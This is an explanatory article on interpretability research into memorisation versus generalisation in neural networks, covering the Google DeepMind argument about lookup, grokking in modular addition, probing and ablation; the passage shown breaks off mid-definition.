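# Memorisation and generalisation inside neural networks: does lookup leave meaningful intermediate representations?

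## Memorising, generalising and what counts as a meaningful intermediate state

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right outputs for a set of examples. The trained network may have learned a rule that also covers new cases (generalisation), or it may have stored the examples more or less one by one (memorisation).

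In one task, a network receives an athlete's name and must output the sport they play. In another, it receives two whole numbers and must output their sum modulo a prime number. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 plus 50 makes 37.

A network can compute the sum through stages that a person can name. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced equally around a circle, 100 stands for 100/113 of a full turn and 50 for 50/113. Together they make one whole turn plus 37/113 of another. The whole turn doesn't change the final position, so the answer is 37. A network that converts each number to an angle, adds the angles and reads off the position therefore gets every pair right, including pairs that were not in its training data. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a version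 of this method in a small trained network, which used sines and cosines instead of the angles themselves.

The athlete's name gives a network less structure to use to find the sport. The network has to combine the first name with the surname, since many people share one or the other, but after that it is hard to think of an intermediate step between "this is LeBron James" and "basketball". The hidden layers may contain properties that a person could recognise, or nothing that anyone could describe except by listing the names.

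### Two kinds of task

In a series of posts on how language models recall facts, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team defined memorisation and generalisation tasks by how much seen examples help with unseen ones. In a pure memorisation task, seen examples do not help beyond giving the base rates of the answers. If half the athletes in the training set play baseball, baseball is a sensible guess for an unfamiliar name, but studying the set more closely will not improve that guess. In the researchers' own example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in naming Donovan Mitchell's team. A lookup table, which lists the output for every input, is the obvious way to solve such a task.

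In a generalisation task, rules learned from seen examples help with unseen ones. For example, a few thousand sums modulo 113 contain enough regularity to determine all the others.

Many real tasks mix memorisation and generalisation. Most English plurals follow a rule (add "s"), but speakers have to memorise exceptions such as "child". Even matching athletes to their sports is not pure memorisation, because guessing the sport from the last part of a name alone is slightly more accurate than guessing from base rates.

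The distinction depends on the inputs as well as the answers. If the network receives each athlete's height along with the name, it has a useful rule to learn, though the athletes and their sports are the same as before. A rule can exist even when the inputs contain very little, as in the addition task. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) presented every number to its networks as a separate abstract symbol, with no digits or order, so nothing in the inputs marked 50 as a neighbour of 51. All the structure was in the table of answers, where the entries constrain one another as in a sudoku. Shuffling the answers among the table's cells would leave the inputs unchanged but make the task pure memorisation.

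"The network memorised" is a different kind of claim, about the weights that training happened to produce. A network has to memorise on a pure memorisation task, but it may either memorise or generalise on a generalisation task. Power and colleagues trained networks on the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which can be worked out by hand. No network generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table, and Power and colleagues judged that the networks had in effect just memorised the examples.

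A single network can also move from memorising to generalising. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Its accuracy on those pairs soon reached 100%, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low, and it generalised only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation "grokking". For most of that time, anyone judging the task by the network's performance on new pairs would have wrongly concluded that the table had no rule.

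### What is inside a network

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers (a vector) and outputs another. The numbers between the network's input and output are its activations, and together they form its hidden state. An intermediate representation is a pattern in these activations, or a property that the pattern encodes.

The kind of layer that matters most for lookup is the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). It multiplies its input vector h by a matrix of weights, which yields one number for each neuron. Every neuron applies a simple non-linear function to its number, and a second matrix mixes the results:

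MLP(h) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. ReLU, a common non-linear function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose x is 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(x + y − 1) equals 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for every other combination. No weighted sum of x and y can do that, so a network needs the non-linearity even to recognise one person from a first name and surname.

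Text enters a network as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. The network learns an embedding for each token, a vector that represents the token in all later computation. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied had embeddings of 128 numbers and a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. Embeddings can contain structure, so a property may be present before the first layer computes anything.

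Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector at each token called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers work on each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, what an early layer writes can remain there until the end, whether or not any later layer uses it.

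A linear probe tests whether a property can be read from activations. A researcher collects hidden states for many inputs, labels them by the property (past or present tense, for example) and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels. The test result is how well the classifier predicts labels for hidden states it was not trained on.

Ablation tests whether a network depends on a particular component. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, then runs the rest of the network and measures how much performance drops. A large drop is evidence that the network relied on the component. A result with no drop is harder to interpret, because networks often carry the same information along several routes.

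In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by representing them as overlapping patterns. A feature is roughly a property that the network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small ReLU networks with artificial features that were sparse, meaning that only a few were present in any one input. One network had to fit five features into two dimensions. Five equally spaced directions in a plane lie 72 degrees apart, so each feature adds about 0.31 of its strength to the readings of its neighbours. A ReLU with a small negative offset can filter out this interference, and real confusion arises only when several features occur together, which sparsity makes rare.

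Superposition would explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons. Still, the possibility of superposition makes hard-to-interpret neurons weaker evidence that a network doesn't represent meaningful properties, because those properties may be represented as directions across many neurons.

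### Three questions to ask of a hidden state

People who call a hidden state meaningful may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence:

- Can a probe decode the property from the hidden state?
- Can a person describe the state more briefly than by listing examples?
- Does the network use the property to reach its answer?

Decoding is the easiest of these to test and to over-interpret. A flexible enough probe can learn to sort hidden states by almost any labels. One safeguard, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. Even then, a good score shows only that the information is available. Belinkov, in his review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), warned that it is not obvious what follows from a successful probe, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats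 the difference between available information and causal use as well established. Probes are also limited to finding properties that someone has labelled.

When the set of inputs is finite, one can describe a neuron exactly by listing its output for each input. For the addition network, this list would have 12,769 entries per neuron. Nanda and colleagues found a much shorter description for most neurons, whose outputs were close to a polynomial of degree two in the sines and cosines of the two inputs, at a single frequency. Such a polynomial has at most fifteen coefficients. A hidden state that stores arbitrary facts might have no description much shorter than the list. The shorter description does not have to use everyday words. Barez and colleagues count as a concept any distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, even one for which people have no natural name, and a formula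 could describe such a concept.

To find out about use, one has to intervene. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, the researcher takes the direction w that a probe has found, removes from the hidden state h whatever lies along it, and lets the network finish its computation:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the answers get worse, the network was probably relying on something along that direction, although the removal may have damaged other properties too. Nanda and colleagues ran a similar test on frequencies. Performance fell to chance when they ablated the few frequencies their analysis had singled out, and improved slightly when they ablated the other 95%.

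A probe can decode a property from a network's hidden state even when the network doesn't need that property for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on pairs of strings made up of the letters a and b. The correct answer was "entailed" if both strings began with the same letter and "not entailed" otherwise. The researchers inserted a letter c into a random half of the strings, at a random position after the first letter, so it had no connection with the answer. A probe could still detect the c from the hidden state well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less of this unneeded information, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason networks retain it.

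In a more realistic version from the same paper, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe could still recover verb tense from one type of network with about 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and it did no better on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. With randomly initialised embeddings, accuracy fell to about 63%. A property found in a hidden layer may therefore have little to do with the task under study.

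The Google DeepMind team found that the property "first name is George" persisted through the part of a language model that looks up athletes' sports. A person can name this property and a probe could presumably find it, but it hardly explains how the model gets from George Brett to baseball.

To count as intermediate, a state must also represent something other than the question or the answer. "Plays basketball" is brief, and later layers can use it, but it is the answer, and "first name is Michael" is part of the question. Meaningful intermediate states in this lookup, if there are any, must represent something else.

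### Why the question arose

The question comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Explanations in that field often take the form of a circuit, a graph of simple operations in which a person can say what each operation passes to the next. In the circuit for modular addition, for example, the network converts numbers to angles, adds the angles, and uses the sum to pick out the answer. If a task provides no intermediate states that a person can describe, the analyst can do little more than write out the table that the network reproduces. The Google DeepMind team took up the problem after they had traced the lookup of athletes' sports to about 50,000 neurons in a language model and could not explain how those neurons did it. They came to suspect that the task itself was the obstacle.

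## The argument that pure lookup has no intermediate concepts to find

In December 2023, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda, János Kramár and Rohin Shah of the Google DeepMind team explained why they suspected that an analyst should not expect to find meaningful intermediate representations in a network that can only memorise. They argued that such a network has nothing meaningful to represent between the question and the answer. Their post, the fourth of five on factual recall, reports no experiments, though its ideas came partly from small networks that the team had trained on random labels for pairs of integers.

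The argument depends on a distinction between microfeatures and macrofeatures. A microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", is so specific that it is true of only one example or a small cluster of near-identical ones. A macrofeature, such as "first name is George", is a property that many examples share. A macrofeature is relevant to a task if it helps to determine the answer. "First name is George" is more or less irrelevant to which sport an athlete plays, but it would be very relevant to guessing whether the athlete is a man.

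The researchers compared these terms to microstates and macrostates in statistical physics. The microstate of a gas is the position and velocity of every molecule, while the macrostate consists of easily measured properties such as pressure, volume and temperature. An engineer needs only the macrostate to work out how hard a gas pushes on a piston. Generalisation is similar, because examples that share the relevant properties get the same answer, however else they differ. A memorisation task is more like asking whether one particular molecule is moving up or down, which requires knowing the microstate.

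They also described two sets of coloured points, where the task is to give a point's colour from its position. In one set, the points form nine clusters in a red and blue checkerboard pattern. A network can work out which cluster a point belongs to and answer with that cluster's usual colour, so "is in cluster 5" is a relevant macrofeature and a plausible intermediate state. Other intermediate states are possible, since small networks trained on this task divide up the plane in different ways, depending on the number of neurons and the random starting weights. In the other set, each point has a random position and a random colour. These points still have macrofeatures, such as "lies in the left half", but none of them helps to determine the colour.

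The argument then runs as follows:

1. By definition, a pure memorisation task has no relevant macrofeatures, because these would help with unseen examples. That leaves microfeatures and irrelevant macrofeatures.
2. Every intermediate state in the network is a combination of microfeatures.
3. The network has no need to represent irrelevant macrofeatures, so these combinations will not match any property that a person would recognise.
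4. Nobody can therefore explain the network's method as a circuit, except in the trivial sense of writing out the whole table and calling that the explanation.

The researchers were not very surprised by this. A lookup table has no internal structure to interpret, and they saw no reason to expect any in a network that computes the same function.

### Reading any neuron as a lookup table

The claim that every intermediate state is a combination of microfeatures sounds like a discovery about networks, but it is true of any function on a finite set of inputs. Call the inputs x₁ to x_N, and let mᵢ(x) equal 1 if x is the input xᵢ and 0 otherwise. Then the output n(x) of any neuron is

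n(x) = n(x₁)·m₁(x) + n(x₂)·m₂(x) + … + n(x_N)·m_N(x)

For any input, every term is zero except one, which equals the neuron's output. In the researchers' example, the output of a neuron that gives 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge is 3 × "is LeBron James" plus 1 × "is Aaron Judge", plus a term for every other athlete. The neuron's non-linear function makes no difference, because n(x) is the output after that function is applied.

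An MLP layer adds up its neurons' outputs with different weights, so its output is a sum of lookup tables, which is itself a lookup table. The same goes for the network's output. Training has to find tables whose sum is high for inputs with one label and low for inputs with the other. Here is a small case with four entities and three neurons:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | + | − | + | − |
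| n₁ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| n₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| n₃ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| n₁ + n₂ − n₃ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The combined output has the right sign for every entity, but no threshold on a single neuron separates the labels. n₁ is higher for A than for B but lower for C than for B. n₂ and n₃ each have the same value for A as for B. If the letters stand for unrelated people, we can say little about what n₁ represents beyond "3 × is A plus 1 × is B".

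The same answers could come from neurons that are much easier to read. Because the network subtracts n₃, adding the same amount to n₁ and n₃ leaves the result unchanged. Adding 5 to both for A and C changes n₁ to (8, 1, 5, 0) and n₃ to (7, 2, 6, 2), and each neuron then separates the labels by itself. Both networks give identical outputs, but an analyst would find two "plus" neurons in this one and none in the original. The table of answers therefore does not determine how the neurons respond.

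On a finite set of inputs, the neurons of a network that generalises are lookup tables too, but some also have a better description, as in the addition network. In an image network, that description might be "there is a vertical edge on the left", which also predicts how the neuron will respond to a new image. The Google DeepMind researchers claim that neurons in a network doing pure memorisation have no such better description. The identity above can't establish this, because it holds whether or not a better description exists.

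The table also leaves out how the network computes its entries. In a network with five MLP layers, the table for a neuron in the fifth layer already includes the effects of the first four. A complete set of tables would show every neuron's value for every input, but not how later neurons get their values from earlier ones, which is what a circuit is meant to explain.

### The argument from description length

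In *Fact Finding*, the opening post of the series, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) supported the argument using minimum description length, the length of the shortest complete description of something. A large table of unrelated facts has no short description, so a network needs many parameters to store it.

The reason is that there are far more possible tables than short descriptions. A table that gives one of K answers to each of F questions can be filled in K^F ways, so it takes F·log₂K bits to pick one out. For the table of sums modulo 113, that is about 87,000 bits, but one sentence stating the rule can replace the table. Random tables almost never have such a shortcut. If a table takes n bits to write out, there are 2ⁿ possible tables but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Hazy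 Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) puts the limit for storing F facts at the order of F·log F bits, which matches this count when there are as many possible answers as questions.

A long description can still be easy to read, as a telephone directory is. The opening post also acknowledges that a network could have one neuron for each athlete, which would let anyone read off what it had stored. But this would be very inefficient. In a layer that works with vectors of 128 numbers, each neuron has 128 input weights and 128 output weights, and this scheme would use all 256 to record a choice between three sports, which takes less than two bits.

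The more important claim is that nothing in training strongly favours a readable implementation of lookup. When a task has a simple algorithm, training can exploit the structure that makes the algorithm work, and the algorithm's steps may show up inside the network. Training on arbitrary facts is more like fitting a curve through a huge number of unrelated points. There are probably many dense, unreadable ways to do that, and Nanda and colleagues were not surprised that their language model had ended up with one.

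This is a reason not to count on readable states, but a weaker reason to rule them out. Gradient descent, the usual training method, does not pick at random from all the weights that would work, and it may favour some kinds of solution for reasons unrelated to their length. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) proves that, for some simple memorised graphs, a direct lookup of each point's neighbours and a method based on the geometry of learned vectors need the same number of bits to within a factor of about two. In such cases, we can't use description length to predict which of the two a network will learn.

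### How much follows from the definition

The absence of relevant macrofeatures is the part of the argument that comes closest to being true by definition, but it still needs a restriction. Many athletes share the property "plays basketball", which determines the answer perfectly because it is the answer. The researchers therefore counted only features available to the network when the lookup begins. This also excludes features that depend on the answer, such as "plays basketball and is taller than 6 feet 8 inches".

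A bigger gap is that the definition concerns properties that help with unseen examples, but a network that memorises only has to get the seen examples right, and a property could help with those by luck. Suppose a coin toss gives each of 100 people the label + or −, and someone checks the labels against 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no properties, such as whether the surname has an even number of letters. Each property will match about 50 of the labels on average, but the best of the thousand will probably match about 66. That property is useless for predicting the next person's label, but a network could still use it as a first guess for the 100 people and store the 34 exceptions. The network would then use an intermediate state that many examples share and that a person could name, even though the task is pure memorisation by definition.

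This would not save the network any space, because a guess that is right 66% of the time saves about 7.5 of the 100 bits, while specifying one property out of a thousand takes about 10. But training does not optimise for the shortest possible network. If a network already represents a property for some other purpose, training might easily lead it to use a lucky match.

A commenter on the posts suggested that language models may memorise in roughly this way, by detecting coincidences and strengthening them. The commenter's example was base64, a code that represents data with 64 printable characters, in which "VA==" stands for the letter T. Someone learning the code might notice that VA followed by T spells VAT, the abbreviation for value added tax, and could then remember the pair by going from "VA==" to the tax to T. "Value added tax" is a meaningful intermediate state, though it has nothing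 to do with how base64 works.

The commenter offered this only as a possibility. If it is right, it would help explain why factual recall is so hard to reverse-engineer, because the intermediate steps would have meanings but an analyst might need to find a different trick for every fact. Google Research's *Thinking to recall* offers a loose parallel. It reports that language models answer simple factual questions better when they first write out related facts. But that finding is about written reasoning that uses relevant facts, so it is not evidence that mnemonic links like the VAT example exist within a network's layers.

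### From "no need to represent" to "does not represent"

A network may represent properties it does not need, such as the letter c in Ravichander and colleagues' strings or "first name is George" in the language model. The Google DeepMind team answered that these unneeded representations are little help in understanding how the lookup works.

That answer is convincing for the letter c, which the network could have ignored, but less convincing for the first name. "George" by itself is a poor clue to an athlete's sport, but the network needs it to tell George Brett from anyone else called Brett. A macrofeature that is irrelevant to the answer by itself can therefore be essential to recognising the person. The first name is still part of the question, though, so it is not the kind of intermediate concept that the argument rules out.

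In some tasks a network may even rely on a concept that points to a different answer from the one it memorised. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied a reasoning task whose correct solution goes through a linking entity, and reports that recall of memorised wrong answers depended on the network's representation of that entity. The task had a rule, so this was not pure memorisation, but the network still used a feature that it apparently did not need for the memorised answer.

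The fourth post claims to rule out circuit-style explanations of pure lookup. The opening post concludes more cautiously that there is "little reason to expect" meaningful intermediate representations, and it describes the fourth post as more philosophical and less rigorous than the others. The argument supports only the more cautious conclusion.

### Whether a partial answer is an intermediate concept

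Partway through a lookup, a network may already have some information about the right answer. In the example with four entities, a threshold of 2 on n₁ gives the right label for every entity except C. The sum n₁ + n₂ is (3, 1, 2, 1), and a threshold of 1.5 on it gives the right label for all four. A probe on this running total would show the answer gradually becoming clearer, as probes do in the language model that looks up athletes' sports.

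A partial answer such as "probably +" has some features of a meaningful state, since it can be described briefly without listing examples and the rest of the network builds on it. But it is only a rougher version of the final answer. Explaining why the total leans towards + for A still requires looking up A's entry in each neuron's table.

The researchers defined their lookup circuit as ending where the model first represents the sport cleanly. This puts the finished answer outside the circuit but leaves partly formed answers inside it, so the claim that pure lookup has no meaningful intermediate states is too strong if taken literally. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only concepts other than the answer, because nothing in a pure memorisation task corresponds to the angles in modular addition.

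### Understanding the organisation without the states

The Google DeepMind researchers left open the possibility that an analyst could understand how a network organises its lookup even if none of the hidden states means anything. One way to organise lookup might be hashing, in which early layers turn names that share parts into nearly unrelated vectors so that later layers can look up each name separately. The researchers tested this idea in the language model Pythia 2.8B.

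Another candidate resembles bagging, which means training many classifiers on random samples of the data and combining their outputs. Each neuron would be a classifier that is right somewhat more often than chance. If the neurons err independently, their mistakes mostly cancel out. For example, a majority vote among 101 independent classifiers that are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time. Someone could understand this arrangement completely without finding a concept in any neuron.

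The researchers had two worries about explanations like these. They knew of no efficient way to search the possible hypotheses, and whenever they disproved one, similar ones remained that were harder to test. They were also unsure how it would help to learn that a network resembles bagging if its intermediate states still meant nothing.

There is now a clear example of an intelligible organisation with meaningless states, although people designed it. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, gave a formula for building an MLP layer that stores facts without any training. Each fact links a key vector kᵢ (for "France", say) to a value vector vᵢ (for "Paris"). Every hidden unit takes two random weighted sums of the input and multiplies them together. If φ(x) is the list of all the hidden units' values for input x, and there are F facts, the output for a query q is

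MLP(q) = (1/F) · Σᵢ vᵢ ⟨φ(kᵢ), φ(q)⟩

The expression in angle brackets is a dot product, which measures how similar the stored key is to the query. The layer therefore returns a mixture of all the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match. On average, the weight is proportional to the square of the ordinary dot product of key and query. With keys of length 1, a key whose dot product with the query is 0.1 gets about a hundredth of the weight of an exact match. The right value dominates the output as long as the wrong ones don't add up to too much.

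The hidden units here have no meaning because their weights are random, but anyone who follows the formula understands how the layer works. The formula sums over every fact, so a full description of the layer must still include the whole table along with the short method. It is also unclear whether trained language models do anything similar, and Garcia and colleagues leave that question for future work.

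*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) provides some evidence that language models recall facts by adding up the outputs of several independent mechanisms, which reinforce one another on the correct answer. These mechanisms are qualitatively different, not interchangeable weak classifiers, so the process only partly resembles bagging.

Other methods aim to locate memorised material without interpreting it. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a circuit of 14 connections, 0.04% of the model, that could reproduce the model's behaviour fairly faithfully on one memorisation task. The paper cautions that this circuit may be only a critical part of the full mechanism. Even a complete circuit would show only where information flows, not what the information means.

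Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* looks for structure in the weights instead. The method measures how sharply a model's error changes as its weights move in a particular direction. Changing a mechanism that many inputs share changes the error a lot, while changing weights that hold a memorised item affects very few examples. This difference can help separate memorised content from general mechanisms, but it does not explain how the model retrieves any particular item.

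The Google DeepMind researchers suggested asking why a network gives an answer rather than how. One way to do this is with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. For a network trained only on a table of facts, the result would be trivial, since the most important example for each fact would presumably be the fact itself. The method could be more informative for a language model, which picks up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text.

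In the hardest cases, an analyst would have little to interpret. In a comment on the opening post by Nanda and colleagues, LawrenceC cited canary strings, which are unique identifiers that people put in documents to check whether a model has trained on them. Language models can often reproduce these strings, and it is hard to see what macrofeature could help them do so. If a model hashes such a string and looks up the result, there may be no interesting feature to recover. LawrenceC hoped that analysts could still understand the circuits that use memorised facts, even if they never understood the recall itself.

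### Memorisation with rules of thumb

Most facts are less isolated than a canary string. The Google DeepMind researchers used the phrase "memorisation with rules of thumb" for mixed tasks such as forming English plurals, where a rule helps but perfect performance still requires memorisation. Such a task can be pictured as a checkerboard of red and blue clusters, with a few points of each colour among the other.

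Suppose a language has 10,000 nouns, of which 100 are irregular. Recording which nouns are irregular takes about 800 bits, plus some more for the irregular forms. A table of 10,000 coin tosses would take 10,000 bits. The savings come from a relevant macrofeature, so it makes sense to look for that feature in the network's hidden layers. The exceptions still form a small lookup table, and the argument that pure lookup has no intermediate concepts applies fully to them.

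Unlike noise, these exceptions are correct. The plural of "child" is "children", so a network that gives "childs" a high probability has made a mistake. If the occasional red point in a blue cluster were a random error, the best answer for every point in the cluster would be "probably blue".

Matching athletes to their sports may also involve a rule of thumb, since a language model could have learned to use the cultural origin of a name as a weak clue. The researchers ignored this for practical purposes because the model was much more accurate than they thought such clues could make it.

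A different kind of rule of thumb links several facts about the same item. In the researchers' illustration, every point has a colour and a shape, and neither can be predicted from its position. But blue points are nearly always circles, and red points nearly always crosses. If half the points are blue and the pattern holds for 95% of all points, storing both facts takes about 1.3 bits per point instead of 2.

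This matters for language models, which store many facts about the same people. An athlete's team determines the sport, so if LeBron James plays for the Lakers, he plays basketball. A network that has to supply both facts could look up the team and derive the sport from it. The team would then be a meaningful intermediate state, even though each fact looks arbitrary given only the name. But the network would still have to look up the team from the name alone.

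## Toy networks that can either memorise or generalise

If pure lookup leaves no meaningful intermediate representations, a network should look different inside when it memorises than when it generalises. The fairest comparison uses one small network that can do both, and varies only the training time, the amount of data or the strength of the penalty on large weights. Researchers have made this comparison with networks that do arithmetic modulo a prime number and with networks that compress artificial data.

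### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to take three tokens (a number a, a number b and an equals sign) and output a score for each of the 113 possible sums. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so weights fade unless they help to fit the data.

The finished network represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle. The angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency. At k = 1 the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle once, and at k = 14 they go round it fourteen times. The network then combines the two inputs using the standard identities

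cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For 100 + 50 at k = 1, the cosines of the two angles are 0.750 and −0.935, and the sines are −0.662 and 0.354. The first identity gives −0.701 + 0.234, or about −0.47, which is the cosine of the angle for 37, the correct sum.

The multiplications are difficult to implement because most of a network only adds. Attention can multiply, since it scales the information it takes from one token by a number that depends on the others. Two of this network's four attention heads (parallel units within the attention layer) approximately multiplied waves of a single frequency, while the other two mainly strengthened the incoming sines and cosines. By the end of the MLP layer, the network had computed the cosine and sine of w(a+b).

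To score a candidate answer c, the network uses a third identity:

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc

The cosine and sine of wc are fixed numbers in the output weights, so this step is a weighted sum. The sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct, because w(a+b−c) is then a whole number of turns.

A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, the wrong answer 29 scores almost as well as 37. The network therefore added up waves at five frequencies. If all five had equal weight, the scores would be:

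| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 29 (wrong) | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

The output weights read the MLP layer along ten directions, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that a single wave in a+b explained between 93% and 98% of the variation along each direction. To test whether the network used these directions, they measured its loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to correct answers. Removing everything along the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. Keeping only those directions halved the original loss. The hidden layer therefore contains a representation that a person can describe in a line and that the network depends on.

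Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights learned the same method, with three or four frequencies instead of five, and mostly different ones. Only the choice of frequencies was therefore an accident of training. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the same method in a diffusion model, a very different kind of network that generates images by gradually removing noise. Pictures of the letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model was trained to draw the letter for the sum of two others modulo 23. It memorised its training pairs first and generalised much later. In the generalising model, attention carried waves at four frequencies, and the next layer contained their products in the combinations that the identities require.

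### What the network held while it only memorised

Once Nanda and colleagues understood the finished circuit, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They wrote the network's scores as a sum of waves in a and b, and defined two measures. They computed the restricted loss using only the waves in a+b at the five final frequencies, plus a constant, to measure how well the network would do with the circuit alone. They computed the excluded loss on the training pairs after removing the five frequencies, to measure how well the network fits those pairs without the circuit.

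These measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the network still gets the training pairs right and the new ones wrong, but the rising excluded loss shows that its answers to the training pairs depend more and more on the circuit. The weights shrink over the same period, which suggests that weight decay drives the change. The network generalises only during cleanup, when most of the memorised material disappears. Before cleanup, the circuit already gave useful answers to new pairs, but the memorised material interfered with them. Keeping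 only the five frequencies made the network more accurate even before it had generalised.

These results show that the network could fit its training pairs without the five frequencies, but they show little about the hidden layer during memorisation. Nanda and colleagues expected a memorised solution to be spread thinly over many frequencies, so that removing five would hardly affect it. The falling excluded loss fits that expectation, but they reverse-engineered the network at the end of training, not after 1,400 passes.

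Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive progress measures like these from the completed mechanism, then apply them to earlier stages of training. The measures can show that the final circuit is missing, but not what is there instead. If the memorising network had sorted its training pairs by some other property that a person could name, the two losses could have followed the same curves as if its neurons had followed no pattern at all.

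### Pictures of hidden units during training

Plotting how each hidden unit responds to its inputs is one way to look for structure without knowing the circuit in advance. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. For each hidden unit, they drew a square grid with one number of the division on each axis and coloured each point by the unit's response to that pair of numbers.

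The transformer reached 99% accuracy on its training data in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to generalise. By then the squares showed very regular patterns, which had been visible earlier in blurred, partial form. This agrees with the progress measures. The long wait before generalisation is therefore a poor example of pure memorisation, because for much of that time the hidden layers already held part of the rule.

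The early, irregular squares are harder to interpret because how regular a square looks depends on the order of the numbers along its sides. Shuffling the numbers would turn a striped square speckled without changing the unit's behaviour. A speckled square therefore shows only that the unit has no obvious pattern when the numbers are in their usual order, not that it has no pattern.

Sheppard and colleagues also tried to make hidden layers more regular during training. Their "unified factored organizer" is a second network that compresses the first network's activations through a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct them. The first network pays a penalty for every reconstruction error:

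total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method rescales the activations before compressing them, so the first network can't avoid the penalty by shrinking them all. The second network learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best, so that it doesn't simply adapt to the irregular ones. With both the penalty and weight decay, a typical run of the division network generalised in about a twelfth of the steps it needed with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the penalty could cut the number of steps more than a hundredfold.

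Sheppard and colleagues base their method on a hypothesis close to the Google DeepMind team's argument about lookup. If a memorised solution treats each example separately, its activations should contain few regularities for another network to learn. The faster generalisation is evidence that pressure towards compressible activations favours the rule over the memorised answers, but it does not measure how compressible a memorising state is.

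A network can also be readable without being compressible. With one neuron for each training example, it would be easy to read, but the neurons would share almost no pattern that a small second network could use.

### A network that knows the rule and the exceptions

In the experiments so far, the rule and the memorised answers agreed on the training examples, so it is hard to tell which produced an answer. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, separated them by putting wrong answers into the training set. They replaced the answers to 35% of the training examples with random numbers, then trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on the resulting set, which covered half of all sums modulo 97. That left about 3,050 training examples that followed the rule and about 1,650 that the network could fit only by memorising.

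The neurons in this network square their input instead of applying a ReLU, which makes it possible to write down an exact solution. A neuron that receives cos wa + cos wb and squares it produces, among other terms,

2 cos wa cos wb = cos w(a+b) + cos w(a−b)

The useful term is the one in a+b. The full solution shifts every neuron's waves by random amounts, arranged so that the useful terms from different neurons add up while the others tend to cancel.

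Doshi and colleagues used this solution to sort the neurons. A discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of weights as a combination of waves, and a neuron that follows the rule should have nearly all its strength in one frequency. They measured this with the inverse participation ratio (IPR). If the transform of a list of weights has components u₁ to u_p, then

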